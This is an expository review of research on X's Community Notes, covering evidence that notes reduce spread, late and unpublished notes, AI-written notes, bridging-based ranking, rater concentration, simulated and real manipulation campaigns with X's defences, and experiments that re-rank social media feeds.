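Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, surveyed Twitter users to test the notes. They randomly showed some people a misleading tweet alone and others the same tweet with its note. In December 2021, notes that passed the old 84% rule made people 22% less likely to agree with the tweet, while notes chosen by the new type of model made them 41% less likely. Users in both parties also found the new model's notes more helpful than the baseline's, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans.

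Twitter used the December survey to choose among several candidate models, which tends to overstate the chosen model's effect. A second survey, in April 2022, found a 26% reduction in agreement. That figure is probably more reliable, though the survey covered only 46 notes. In a separate experiment on the live site, people whom Twitter randomly chose to see notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts with notes.

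Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, measured how notes affect a post's spread. They matched posts that received a visible note with similar posts that did not, and compared how reposts changed in both groups after the note appeared. Across 40,900 posts, notes reduced later reposts by 61.2% on average. The reduction was smaller for political posts and influential accounts, but still substantial. Notes also increased the odds that users deleted their posts by 94.3%.

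The larger figure does not necessarily conflict with Twitter's own experiment. If one person doesn't repost something, their followers may never see it or get the chance to repost it, so small changes in individual behaviour can accumulate. The matching can't rule out every difference between the two groups, but the researchers found no meaningful difference in trend before the notes appeared. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, also found fewer reposts, likes, replies and views once a post had a note.

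People seem to trust notes more than labels that only mark a post as misleading. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) cites an experiment that attributed most of this difference to the note's explanation and little to greater trust in community fact-checkers.

Vu and Saling compared notes with professional fact-checks, using 102 participants and invented posts about homelessness. Average confidence in the false claims dropped from 55.0% to 47.4% after a community note and from 55.4% to 49.2% after a check in the style of Reuters. The difference was not significant, but a study this small could easily have missed a real one. The researchers also wrote the notes themselves, so the result is evidence about the format more than about the quality of notes by real volunteers.

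Notes do less to change the people they correct. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no detectable drop in these users' misleading posts after a correction. Notes can also make a discussion angrier. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a study in which notes increased anger in replies by 13.2% and moral outrage by 16.0%.

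### Late notes and missing notes

Notes often appear too late to prevent much of a post's spread. In Chuai and colleagues' data, the median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, but posts took an average of only 6.25 hours to receive half the reposts they would get in their first 36 hours. Notes therefore reduced total reposts over those 36 hours by only 14.9%. The researchers estimated that the reduction would have been 52.3% if every note had appeared two hours after its post.

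Most notes never appear at all. Andreou and Sirivianos analysed 2.33 million notes that had at least five ratings and found that X had published 10.85% of them. The share depended heavily on the subject:

| Subject | Notes published |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| Covid and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

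Community Notes publishes the fewest notes on topics where political camps are furthest apart, because people from both camps can agree that a fake cryptocurrency giveaway is a scam but often disagree about which claims on immigration are misleading.

Some hidden notes are no loss, because they are wrong or argue that a post needs no correction. But Mohammadi and colleagues cite a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US election never appeared. They also cite a finding that 91% of posts with a proposed note never displayed one. A missing note can mislead readers. Andreou and Sirivianos describe an experiment in which putting warnings on some false headlines made unlabeled false ones seem more accurate.

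A note may also stay hidden because too few people have rated it. Only 7.76% of notes in Greek were published, and the median Greek note had 19 ratings, compared with 37 worldwide. After adjusting for the number of ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos put the Greek publication rate at 11.68%, close to the global average. Greek notes mainly needed more raters, which a looser rule about agreement would not supply.

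Meta publishes less information about its version. It says that 1.4 million American contributors have produced more than 50,000 notes, and that over 200 million people in the US saw one in July 2026. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, pointed out that this is only about one note for every 28 contributors. The audience figure shows that notes can reach many people, but not how many misleading posts went without one.

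### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, AI accounts have written some of the notes on X, but people still rate them. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the think tank R Street, covers the first seven months. Twenty-four AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, and their share of all new notes rose from 0.2% in September to 12.7% in March 2026.

X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. Among notes that reached a final verdict, raters judged 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes helpful, but only about a fifth of the AI notes reached a verdict.

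AI accounts could write notes only about posts they classed as misleading, whereas 17.6% of human notes said that a post was not misleading. This difference can't explain the whole gap in display rates, because even if X displayed none of those human notes, its display rate for the other human notes would be only 10.8%.

AI notes also had the advantage on political topics, where X displayed 15.8% of notes written by AI and 5.7% of those written by people, according to R Street. Raters were less likely to reject AI notes as biased or speculative, which suggests that neutral wording helps a note win support from both camps. AI notes also required less work from raters, with 304 ratings for each note displayed compared with 908 for human notes.

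The AI writers' main weakness was choosing what to correct. In half of the unhelpful ratings on AI notes, the rater said the post didn't need a note, compared with 42.4% for human notes. Some of these AI notes accurately checked a factual detail in an obvious joke. AI notes also received verdicts only slightly sooner after being written, at a median of 6.0 hours compared with 6.3 for human notes, because both still had to wait for human raters.

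AI has also concentrated note-writing among fewer accounts. Seven AI accounts each wrote over 2,000 notes, while only one person wrote more than 1,000. R Street warned that a few operators, whose identities are mostly unknown, could introduce a consistent slant. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) cites an article in the publication Indicator that put AI's share of notes much higher, attributing half of them to eight bots. The two figures may cover different periods.

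Requiring agreement between camps protects somewhat against slanted notes but less against a slanted choice of which posts to correct. Suppose an operator corrects 500 false posts from one party and ignores 500 equally false posts from the other. Each note could be accurate, neutral and acceptable to both camps, so all 500 could pass the model, yet readers would see only one party being corrected.

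### Bridging-based ranking for feeds

Bridging-based ranking favors content approved by people who usually disagree. Community Notes is its largest application, but the same idea could order posts in a feed. Wojcik and colleagues mention two earlier uses. One research group made a leaderboard of Twitter users whose tweets both Democrats and Republicans liked. Polis, a tool for public consultations, groups participants by how they vote on one another's statements and highlights statements that all the groups support.

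A simple version for a feed could rank each post by its lowest approval rate in any camp. Suppose equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing readers see two posts:

| Post | Left-wing readers who like it | Right-wing readers who like it | All readers who like it | Lower of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 2% | 31% | 2% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Ranking by total likes puts A first, while bridging puts B first. Even if every left-wing reader liked A, its bridging score would remain 2%. A group like the Digg Patriots therefore could not promote a story by organising its own side, and if the same rule applied to negative votes, it could not bury one that way either. But counting by camp does not make the votes within a camp representative. If only the most active people on the right react, their 20% is still treated as the figure for the whole right.

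Trials on posts have been modest. In a related effort, Facebook tried to promote news that a broad range of readers engaged with, and Revel and colleagues scored comments by their lowest approval rate among the left, centre and right. X has piloted a feature that asks some Community Notes contributors to rate posts chosen using early likes. It wants to develop an algorithm for finding posts that people with different perspectives like. Social Media Today reported that the ratings do not affect a post's reach, although X may later use them to highlight posts. The pilot can therefore test whether X can identify such posts, but not how promoting them would change a feed.

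Raters of a note answer a fairly narrow question about whether it helps readers understand a post, whereas a like in a feed can mean agreement, amusement or loyalty to the author. A system can also leave a post without a note when the camps disagree, but a feed still has to show posts. If it favors posts that both camps like, pet photos and sports results may do better than reporting on immigration, just as notes about scams do better than notes about elections.

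Highlighting agreement might still make a feed less hostile. Columbia Journalism Review accepts that this could help with polarisation. But it argues that such programmes fail to address misinformation on divisive topics, because people on opposing sides often disagree about whether a post is misleading.

### Agreement and truth

Two camps can agree on a false statement or disagree about a true one, so agreement is not a reliable test of accuracy. Baxter, one of the algorithm's designers, replies that on a polarising subject, someone inclined to dislike a note will "fact-check it from every angle possible" before calling it helpful. Notes that pass this scrutiny tend to be accurate and neutral and to cite primary sources.

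Some evidence supports this argument. Mohammadi and colleagues report that contributors' judgements agree closely with those of professional fact-checkers. The Birdwatch surveys are weaker evidence because they measured whether notes changed people's minds, with no independent check of whether the notes were true.

Baxter's argument also depends on a hostile reader who is willing to check the note. If both camps believe the same rumour, nobody has a reason to examine a note that supports it. *The Laziness of the Crowd* warns that raters' reluctance to make an effort could undermine the system, and a hostile rater can save effort by rejecting a note without checking it. The notes on display may still be reliable in that case, but the system will hide many others that are equally good, so agreement is more useful for filtering out bad notes than for finding every good one.

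### More than one kind of disagreement

A single viewpoint number can represent only one kind of disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one was enough by fitting the model to 212.9 million ratings with two viewpoint numbers for each rater and each note. The first number matched the left-right divide. They interpreted the second as trust in institutions, such as health agencies and major news organisations, because notes about Covid and Ukraine were furthest from the centre on that scale.

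Adding viewpoint numbers always lets a model fit old data better, so the researchers also tested its predictions on ratings they had left out of the fitting. On a slightly later set of data, the typical error fell from 0.377 with no viewpoint numbers to 0.309 with one and 0.290 with two, but only to 0.289 with three.

They then estimated raters' viewpoints from their ratings on eight other subjects and used those estimates to predict the same people's ratings of notes on Covid and Ukraine. The second number improved these predictions more than the first. This is good evidence for a second lasting disagreement, but weaker evidence for the label "trust in institutions", because the second number in this test did not clearly match the one in the main analysis.

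The second divide matters for which notes readers see. Among heavily rated notes that caused little disagreement between left and right, X published 71.5% of those that also caused the least disagreement across the second divide, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most.

Suppose two left-wing and two right-wing people rate a note that cites a health agency. In each camp, one rater trusts the agency and calls the note helpful, while the other distrusts it and calls the note unhelpful. On a left–right line, each camp is evenly split, so the note looks mediocre. A second line, for trust in institutions, would show that the raters who trust institutions all support the note.

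Knowing about the disagreement does not settle whether to publish the note. The note has a low helpfulness score in both models, and Andreou and Sirivianos acknowledge that some of these notes may really be less helpful. Requiring agreement across both divides would be stricter than the present rule and could hide more notes. If agreement across either divide were enough, more notes would be published, including some that most people on one side of the other divide reject.

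X says it uses one number to avoid overfitting, or mistaking chance patterns in the data for real ones. That was reasonable in 2022, when the model had about 124,000 ratings and a second number reduced its error only from 0.076 to 0.073. It is less convincing now that there are over a thousand times as many ratings. Wojcik and colleagues had expected to add more such numbers as more contributors joined.

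### Minorities with unpopular claims

Bridging protects a political minority that forms one of the opposing camps. If 70% of raters are on the left and 30% on the right, a simple majority vote would let the left publish notes without any support from the right, but bridging requires some.

Ranking by agreement between opposing camps offers much less to a minority that both camps dislike. Suppose two camps each contain 45% of raters and a small religious group makes up the other 10%. If both large camps believe a false rumour about this group, a correction that only its members support will stay hidden, however accurate it is. A feed ranked this way could similarly push down a campaign for a just reform that most people on both sides still oppose.

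Majority voting would not help the religious group either, so this is not a reason to return to it. But bridging can also reduce the influence of people who hold unpopular views. Contributors earn the right to write notes by agreeing with eventual verdicts, and the 2022 model dropped raters who disagreed too often, so someone who was right when both camps were wrong could lose influence. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a proposal to weight raters by their demonstrated reliability instead of their agreement with others.

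The danger is greater where a government persecutes a minority or punishes dissent, because people may be afraid to rate honestly. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content policies, said that one factor guiding any expansion of notes abroad should be safeguards in repressive countries.

A feed can fill some places by bridging and others by a different rule. Under justified representation, the rule that Revel and colleagues tested, the religious group in the example could claim one of ten places without either camp's approval, and bridging could decide most of the others.

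## How small groups still sway Community Notes

X's Community Notes requires agreement between opposing camps, which stops one camp from publishing a note by itself, but some raters still have more influence than others. A fairly small share of people supply most of the ratings. Simulations suggest that a determined minority could hide good notes or publish bad ones, and organised users seem to have got some notes removed from the live site.

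### Who does the rating

*Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) analyses X's public record of about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people from January 2021 to December 2025. The most active fifth of raters gave about 80% of the ratings, which works out to an average of roughly 566 each, compared with 35 for everyone else. The inequality grew as the programme expanded in 2022 and has changed little since.

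Active raters also tend to keep rating notes on posts by the same accounts. For accounts with a known party leaning, the researchers counted how many different ones each person's ratings covered. They estimate from fitted curves that someone who has rated 500 such notes has covered about 234 accounts, whereas random choice would have produced about 360. This need not be deliberate targeting, since people often rate the notes they happen to see, and they see the same accounts every day.

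To estimate raters' politics, Nudo and colleagues treated each rating as a vote for or against the party of the post's author. Calling a correction of a Republican's post helpful counted against Republicans, and calling it unhelpful counted for them. They scored everyone with at least 30 such ratings from −1 (always sided with Democrats) to +1 (always sided with Republicans).

The average was −0.08, so the raters as a whole were fairly balanced. But the most active tenth leaned Republican and split more sharply into two camps. The distance between the camps, relative to the spread within them, was 4.17 in this group and 2.80 among the least active tenth. A value above 2 indicates two distinct groups.

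This score can make people look more partisan than they are. Someone who rates 50 accurate notes on Republicans' posts as helpful gets −1, even if they would have rated accurate notes on Democrats' posts the same way. Some of the sharper split among the busiest raters may also be statistical, because scores based on more ratings are less noisy. These raters mostly take one party's side, but the data don't show whether their ratings are wrong.

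DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that by October 2026 six AI writers, all run by X itself, also dominated note-writing.

### Removing the busiest raters

Nudo and colleagues then reran X's published code without the most active raters. With just ten of them removed, 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes (3%) would not have been shown. Another 7,768 notes would have lost the label "not helpful".

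Removing 10,000 people had a much larger effect. Of all the notes labelled "not helpful" in either the original run or the new one, only 69% had the label in both. If the two lists were equally long, about 18% of each would be missing from the other. These 10,000 people made up 0.77% of raters, a hundred times the percentage the paper gives. The paper also says outcomes often depend on "a few dozen" users, but it tested removing ten and then 100, with nothing in between.

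Ten people out of 1.3 million could affect 3% of displayed notes, but the researchers did not try removing the same number of ratings at random to see whether the effect was similar. A note that scores just above the threshold of 0.40 might fall below it after almost any change in the data, so some of the 3% may reflect borderline scores more than the influence of these ten people. The researchers also switched off a rule that freezes a note's status after two weeks, so old notes could change in the rerun even though they could no longer change on X.

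If removing ten people hides 4,587 notes, their ratings were helping to keep those notes on display. These raters may just be diligent volunteers. The rerun is good evidence that Community Notes depends heavily on a few people, but it does not show that they abuse their position.

Nudo and colleagues suggest limiting how much each person can contribute or giving hyperactive raters less weight. X already has a related check, described in *Gaming Consensus*, a study by Stanford researchers and X's Community Notes team. X recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters, which would be about 1,300 people. If the new score is too low, the note must collect more ratings before it can appear. This stops hyperactive raters from getting a note displayed without support from others, but it doesn't help notes they are keeping hidden.

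### Notes that disappear

X keeps recalculating a note's score after displaying it. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024. They found that 30.2% later lost their helpful status and disappeared.

Displaying a note brings it more ratings. The number rose by 17.3% for notes that stayed up and by 89.5% for notes that later disappeared. Most of the new ratings were favourable. People whose past ratings resembled the note writer's became more positive, but people with opposite rating histories became more negative.

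These opponents gave only 7.9% of the ratings in the four hours before and after display. On notes that later disappeared, their change in attitude amounted to about one extra net "not helpful" rating every three hours. Rerunning the algorithm without the opponents' later ratings raised the disappeared notes' scores more than other notes' scores.

Chuai and colleagues conclude that polarised or strategic rating explains the disappearances better than poor quality does. The rerun only weakly supports this, because almost any note's score will rise if its critics are left out. The researchers also point out that ratings as a whole stayed favourable, but bridging is designed not to rely on a favourable majority. A note that seemed acceptable to both camps after 20 ratings may turn out to be one-sided after 100.

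Better evidence is that opponents turned against notes citing high-quality sources, which is hard to explain if they were only trying to remove bad notes. Notes were also more likely to disappear from posts about politics or health, and from posts by accounts that were verified or had many followers. The study cannot show whether the opponents were organised or reacted the same way independently.

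Ordinary disagreement can also prevent a note from appearing, even when nobody is attacking the system. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, a false rumour spread that one candidate had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late count. DiResta reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that contributors wrote fifty notes to correct it, but none won enough agreement to appear.

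### Simulated attempts to hide good notes

Researchers cannot tell from real records which raters are acting in bad faith or which notes deserve to appear. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore simulated 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, so that they knew both. They matched the number of ratings per person and per note to X's real data. Each note had a true helpfulness and a true viewpoint, and honest raters responded to these with some randomness. The researchers then ran X's code on the simulated ratings.

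The "bad raters" in the simulation rated unhelpful notes honestly but rated helpful notes as if they were unhelpful. When they did this to every helpful note, only unhelpful notes appeared once bad raters made up about 12% of all raters.

When the bad raters attacked good notes from only one side, they needed to be about 20% of raters to hide all of those notes. Notes from the other side were almost unaffected. If the honest raters were polarised, or mostly rated notes from one side, a smaller group could succeed. In the most vulnerable case, 5% was enough to hide 90% of the targeted notes.

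A rough calculation shows why a minority can do this. In X's data, the overall average in the model is about 0.17, and so is the average rater's leniency. A note that everyone calls helpful can therefore score at most 1 − 0.17 − 0.17 = 0.66. Each percentage point of "not helpful" ratings lowers this by 0.01, unless differences in viewpoint explain those ratings, so at 27% the score is below 0.40. If 15% of honest raters already dislike the note, a hostile group needs only about 13% of the ratings.

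X filters out raters who often disagree with the model's verdicts. This filter removed most of the indiscriminate bad raters while they were rare, but it stopped working when they reached about 12%, because by then they were influencing the verdicts they were checked against. When bad raters targeted only one side, most of the people the filter removed were honest.

These percentages are less alarming given how many people they represent. X's data contained 1.15 million raters when Truong and colleagues did their study, so 5% would be about 58,000 people and 20% about 230,000. Nobody has found a hostile group of that size.

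A small group could concentrate on a few notes instead. According to *Gaming Consensus*, only about half of all notes have 26 or more ratings. On a note with 26, eight people could supply 31% of the ratings. But the simulation scattered bad raters at random across the notes, so it did not test a small group whose members all rate the same note.

The simulation also made the attackers unusually capable, since they responded to each note's true helpfulness and, in the main tests, always behaved consistently. It included the filter but not X's other safeguards. Its settings reproduced the overall mix of ratings on X, but many other settings did so equally well, including some with very different levels of polarisation. Even without bad raters, the simulated system hid roughly 40% of good notes.

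The study is strong evidence that the core model can fail when a sizeable minority acts in bad faith, but much weaker evidence of how large that minority would have to be on X.

### Simulated agreement between false opponents

*Gaming Consensus* examined the opposite danger, that a group could get a poor note displayed. Because Community Notes infers viewpoints from past ratings, members of the group could build rating histories that make them look like opponents. The software would then count their agreement on a note as agreement between people with opposing views.

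The researchers simulated 100 such accounts, whose viewpoints ended up between −0.4 and 0.4. They then took real notes that were less than two weeks old in January 2025 and estimated how many extra ratings each would need to reach the display threshold. The table shows the share of notes that could reach the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings.

| Notes with a score below | Attackers' viewpoints between −0.4 and 0.4 | Attackers' viewpoints between −1 and 1 |
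|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (the "not helpful" threshold) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes below the display threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The study's best-known figure, 10.7%, covers the lower half of notes and assumes that attackers can take on any viewpoint found among real raters. The figure was 7.0% for the range of viewpoints that the simulated accounts actually reached. The notes had low scores in the model but were not necessarily inaccurate, and some may have been good notes that had not yet collected enough support.

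The researchers' calculation covers only the core model and adds ratings while holding everything else fixed. On the live site, displaying a bad note would draw attention to it and might bring enough critical ratings to remove it. The scrutiny that can remove an accurate note after display therefore also helps defend against manipulation.

The researchers also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. The effect can be pictured on a graph with raters' viewpoints along the bottom and their ratings up the side. If everything about the raters stays fixed, the model in effect fits a straight line to these points. The line's slope is the note's viewpoint, and its height where the raters' viewpoint is zero is the note's helpfulness.

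Suppose all the raters so far have viewpoints near −0.5 and call the note helpful. The line the model fits to ratings by viewpoint is nearly flat. If someone at −1 then calls the note unhelpful, the line climbs steeply from −1 to −0.5 and is higher still at zero, the centre. The model has estimated what people in the centre would think without any ratings from them. A line that passed exactly through a rating of 0 at −1 and a rating of 1 at −0.5 would reach 2 at the centre, though the penalty on large numbers keeps the real increase much smaller.

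This requires raters tightly clustered on one side and a critic further out on the same side. According to a plain-language summary of *Gaming Consensus*, it happens only "in unusual cases". X also requires at least four helpful ratings, sometimes more, from each side of the viewpoint scale, so the note in this example could not appear. Accounts that had already spread themselves across the scale would easily meet that requirement.

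Manipulating one note costs about $30 by the study's estimate, nearly all of it for ten phone plans at $3 a month. The estimate leaves out the six months each account has to wait before it can rate. Reusing the accounts would reduce the cost per note but give X more chances to notice that they always vote together.

### Campaigns on the live site

The publication Indicator found what may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes. During the 2024 UK general election, five accounts repeatedly defended posts by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and others connected to the Conservative Party. They wrote notes saying no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words, and rated 97% of the corrective notes on the same posts as unhelpful. Two of the five were active almost exclusively during the election.

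The campaign covered 84 posts, and an unusually high proportion of the notes on them lost their helpful status. It did not always succeed, and some of its objections were correct. Indicator could not establish who was behind it. The Conservative and Labour press offices and X did not respond to Indicator's questions.

The identical wording is good evidence that the accounts worked together, but it is harder to show that they caused the notes to disappear. Chuai and colleagues found that notes on political posts and on posts by prominent accounts were more likely to disappear anyway, and Sunak's posts were both. Notes on his posts are therefore best compared with notes on other leading politicians' posts, not with notes in general. Still, five accounts could plausibly have caused the disappearances, since *Gaming Consensus* calculated that, in the core model, a handful of hostile ratings could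 bring many displayed notes below the threshold.

Columbia Journalism Review described a second campaign, run openly on Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers. After a note corrected an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy, the channel posted, "Please rate this community note as not helpful". The note had reached helpful status about three hours after it was proposed, and lost that status after about a day. Researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found at least twenty other cases in which this channel or another had urged subscribers to vote against notes.

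The channel's request was public, so someone certainly tried to organise the ratings, but we don't know whether it worked. Only registered contributors can rate notes, and nobody knows how many subscribers were registered or did as the channel asked. About three in ten displayed notes disappear anyway, so one note disappearing after an appeal is weak evidence that the appeal caused it. Comparing all twenty or so targeted notes with similar untargeted ones would be much more informative.

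These cases show that people try to suppress notes on X and that some probably succeed, but not how common this is. The campaigns researchers have found left obvious traces, such as copied text or public instructions, and a more careful group might leave none. Neither case resembles the false agreement simulated in *Gaming Consensus*, which no one has documented on the live site.

### X's defences

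X updated its detection of coordinated raters in May 2025, according to BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025). The software now also checks for coordination between note writers and raters. When it finds an unusual pattern, it can discard the ratings or recalculate the note's score without them.

The Stanford and X researchers added another defence that works much like random-sample voting. Some contributors rate notes they come across or seek out, while others respond to a request from X. The software now calculates a second score using only the ratings X requested. If this differs too much from the score based on all ratings, X does not display the note. Ten accounts among more than a million would seldom be asked to rate the note they wanted to promote.

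*Gaming Consensus* estimates that requesting ratings from 1% of contributors would force an attacker to control 100 times as many accounts, raising the cost per note from about $30 to about $3,000. These figures come from the paper's cost model, not from observed attacks. The paper does not report how many attempts the new check has stopped or how many good notes it has blocked. Four of its seven authors work on Community Notes at X, so they know the system in detail but also have an interest in showing that its defences work. X publishes its code and data, which lets outsiders check some of these claims but also helps attackers study the system.

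Most of these defences prevent suspicious support from getting a note displayed, but the campaigns that researchers have observed tried to get notes taken down. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, X said that it would stop anomalous ratings from "contributing to notes achieving helpful status". Social Media Today took this to cover coordinated downvoting too, but X mentioned only helpful status in the statement. The check on requested ratings can likewise keep a note hidden but cannot restore one.

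X gives displayed notes a little protection. In some cases, a note that appeared with a score of 0.40 stays up until its score drops below 0.39. By the rough calculation above, that margin would offset just one extra percentage point of hostile ratings. The two-week freeze protects notes that survive that long, but the note about Jacqueline Kennedy lost its status within about a day. X could also keep a displayed note up for as long as the people X had asked for ratings still found it helpful.

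Stricter checks also make it harder for good notes to appear, and most notes already go unpublished. Since late 2025, X has used a second model to publish some notes with fewer ratings, according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026). This may help accurate notes appear sooner, but it also lets a small group supply a larger share of a note's ratings.

*Needs More Ratings* also points out that nobody has formally defined what bridging-based ranking guarantees, but justified representation specifies exactly how large a group must be to have a claim to a place. Without a comparable guarantee, researchers have to test bridging to find out how many hostile raters it can withstand.

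## Experiments that re-rank real feeds

Community Notes determines which notes appear under a post but doesn't change the order of the feed. Several research teams have tested what happens when feeds are no longer ranked by engagement. Most worked without the platform's help, by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that could read or rearrange their feed before it appeared on screen. Changing the ranking had a large effect on what people saw but only a small one on what they thought of their political opponents.

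### What users react to and what they say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed. Over two weeks in February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

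Readers rated tweets from the engagement feed as angrier than those from the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile towards political opponents, by 0.24. (The standard deviation measures how widely ratings of the chronological tweets varied.) The engagement tweets also made readers feel worse about the other party, by 0.17, and slightly better about their own. These were reactions to single tweets, so they don't show that the feed changed anyone's attitudes for long.

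In the version published in 2025, the researchers reported that users overall wanted to see the engagement feed's tweets slightly more than the chronological feed's, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they wanted to see its political tweets less than the chronological feed's, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's selections therefore matched users' preferences poorly mainly for political tweets.

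Replies may be part of the reason. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American X users about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used software to identify the values expressed in posts. Users' values had an average correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values X's algorithm promoted among those posts.

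Likes and reposts matched users' values fairly well. Replies matched them much less, and Democrats' replies went to posts that leaned slightly against their values, presumably because people often reply to argue. Under the weights X published in 2023, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like, so a user who argued with a post could be shown more posts like it. The evidence for this explanation is weak because Epstein and colleagues had usable reactions from only 149 people.

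Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on what users said they wanted. They scored each of a user's roughly 20 tweets 1 if the user wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and -1 if the user didn't want to, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as in Twitter's feed.

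Suppose four of the 20 tweets in a reader's feed attack the reader's own party, four attack the other party and 12 attack nobody. The reader wants to see none of the attacks on their own party, two of the attacks on the other party and eight of the other tweets. A feed with only those ten tweets reduces the share of attacks from 40% to 20%, but every remaining attack is on the other party. Milli and colleagues compared this kind of feed with Twitter's and found no significant difference in how readers felt about either party.

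The side effect might be smaller on a real platform, which could choose from far more than 20 tweets. Readers might welcome polite posts from the other side, but the pool may have contained few of them, since Twitter's engagement ranking had selected about half of it.

### Turning the algorithm off

In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested whether engagement ranking changes attitudes. For seven weeks in 2023, they randomly assigned active American X users (4,965 of them, according to an article from QUT, an Australian university) to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more, and their policy priorities shifted 4.7 percentage points in a conservative direction.

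Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had little effect, according to a summary from Nature Asia. A likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts still appeared after the switch. If so, turning off a ranking rule does not undo its effect on which accounts people follow. Gauthier and colleagues detected no effect on which party people identified with.

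Facebook and Instagram seemed to behave differently. Clementson (2026) describes, in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, an experiment by Guess and colleagues during the 2020 US election that changed what users saw but did not measurably change several political attitudes over three months. However, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* notes that Facebook made emergency changes to its normal feed after that election to limit false claims of voter fraud. So for part of the experiment, the researchers were comparing the chronological feed with a normal feed that contained less misinformation than usual.

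### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching to chronological order changes the whole feed, so it is an imprecise test of whether hostile posts cause hostility. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Science*, 2025) reports an experiment that changed the position of only the hostile posts.

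The extension sent each participant's X feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hatred of the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile. Before the intervention, such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw.

The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with the feed unchanged for the first three, and 1,256 people completed it. The researchers divided them between two trials, each with a control group that kept X's normal order:

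| Trial | Participants | Change in exposure to hostile posts | Change in warmth towards the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | 727 | −91.2% | +2.11 degrees |
| Hostile posts added at random positions | 529 | +23.1% | −2.48 degrees |

Participants rated their warmth on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. Both estimates are imprecise. The first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. That imprecision may be why a 23% increase in exposure seems to have had as much effect as a 91% cut.

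People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, by about five points out of 100 for anger and four for sadness, but the difference had disappeared in the survey after the experiment. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so it is unlikely that many gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

This is a form of quality-based ranking, since it judges what a post says and ignores who reacted to it.

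### Limiting the most extreme posters

In their *Nature* paper, *Redesigning Algorithms to Intervene on Social Norm Misperceptions During a National Election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues tested a feed that reduced the reach of a small group of extreme, very active posters. They studied 2,000 American Bluesky users over the eight weeks around the 2024 election. Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds, so the researchers could write the ranking rules themselves. They randomly assigned each participant to this "diversified extremity" feed, a chronological feed, or an engagement-based feed modelled on those of X and Meta.

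Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) puts the post-election increase in political posts at 57.3%, so the 80% probably refers to outrage. People with the engagement feed also came to think their network was more hostile to the other party.

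The diversified feed contained less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed. It is unclear how much of this came from limiting extreme posters, because two descriptions of the feed, both from Brady's own university, differ. Kellogg Insight reports that the feed only reduced the visibility of accounts that engagement ranking over-amplifies, regardless of what they posted. Northwestern University reports that it also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. If the second description is right, part of the reduction in toxicity came from selecting against toxic posts directly.

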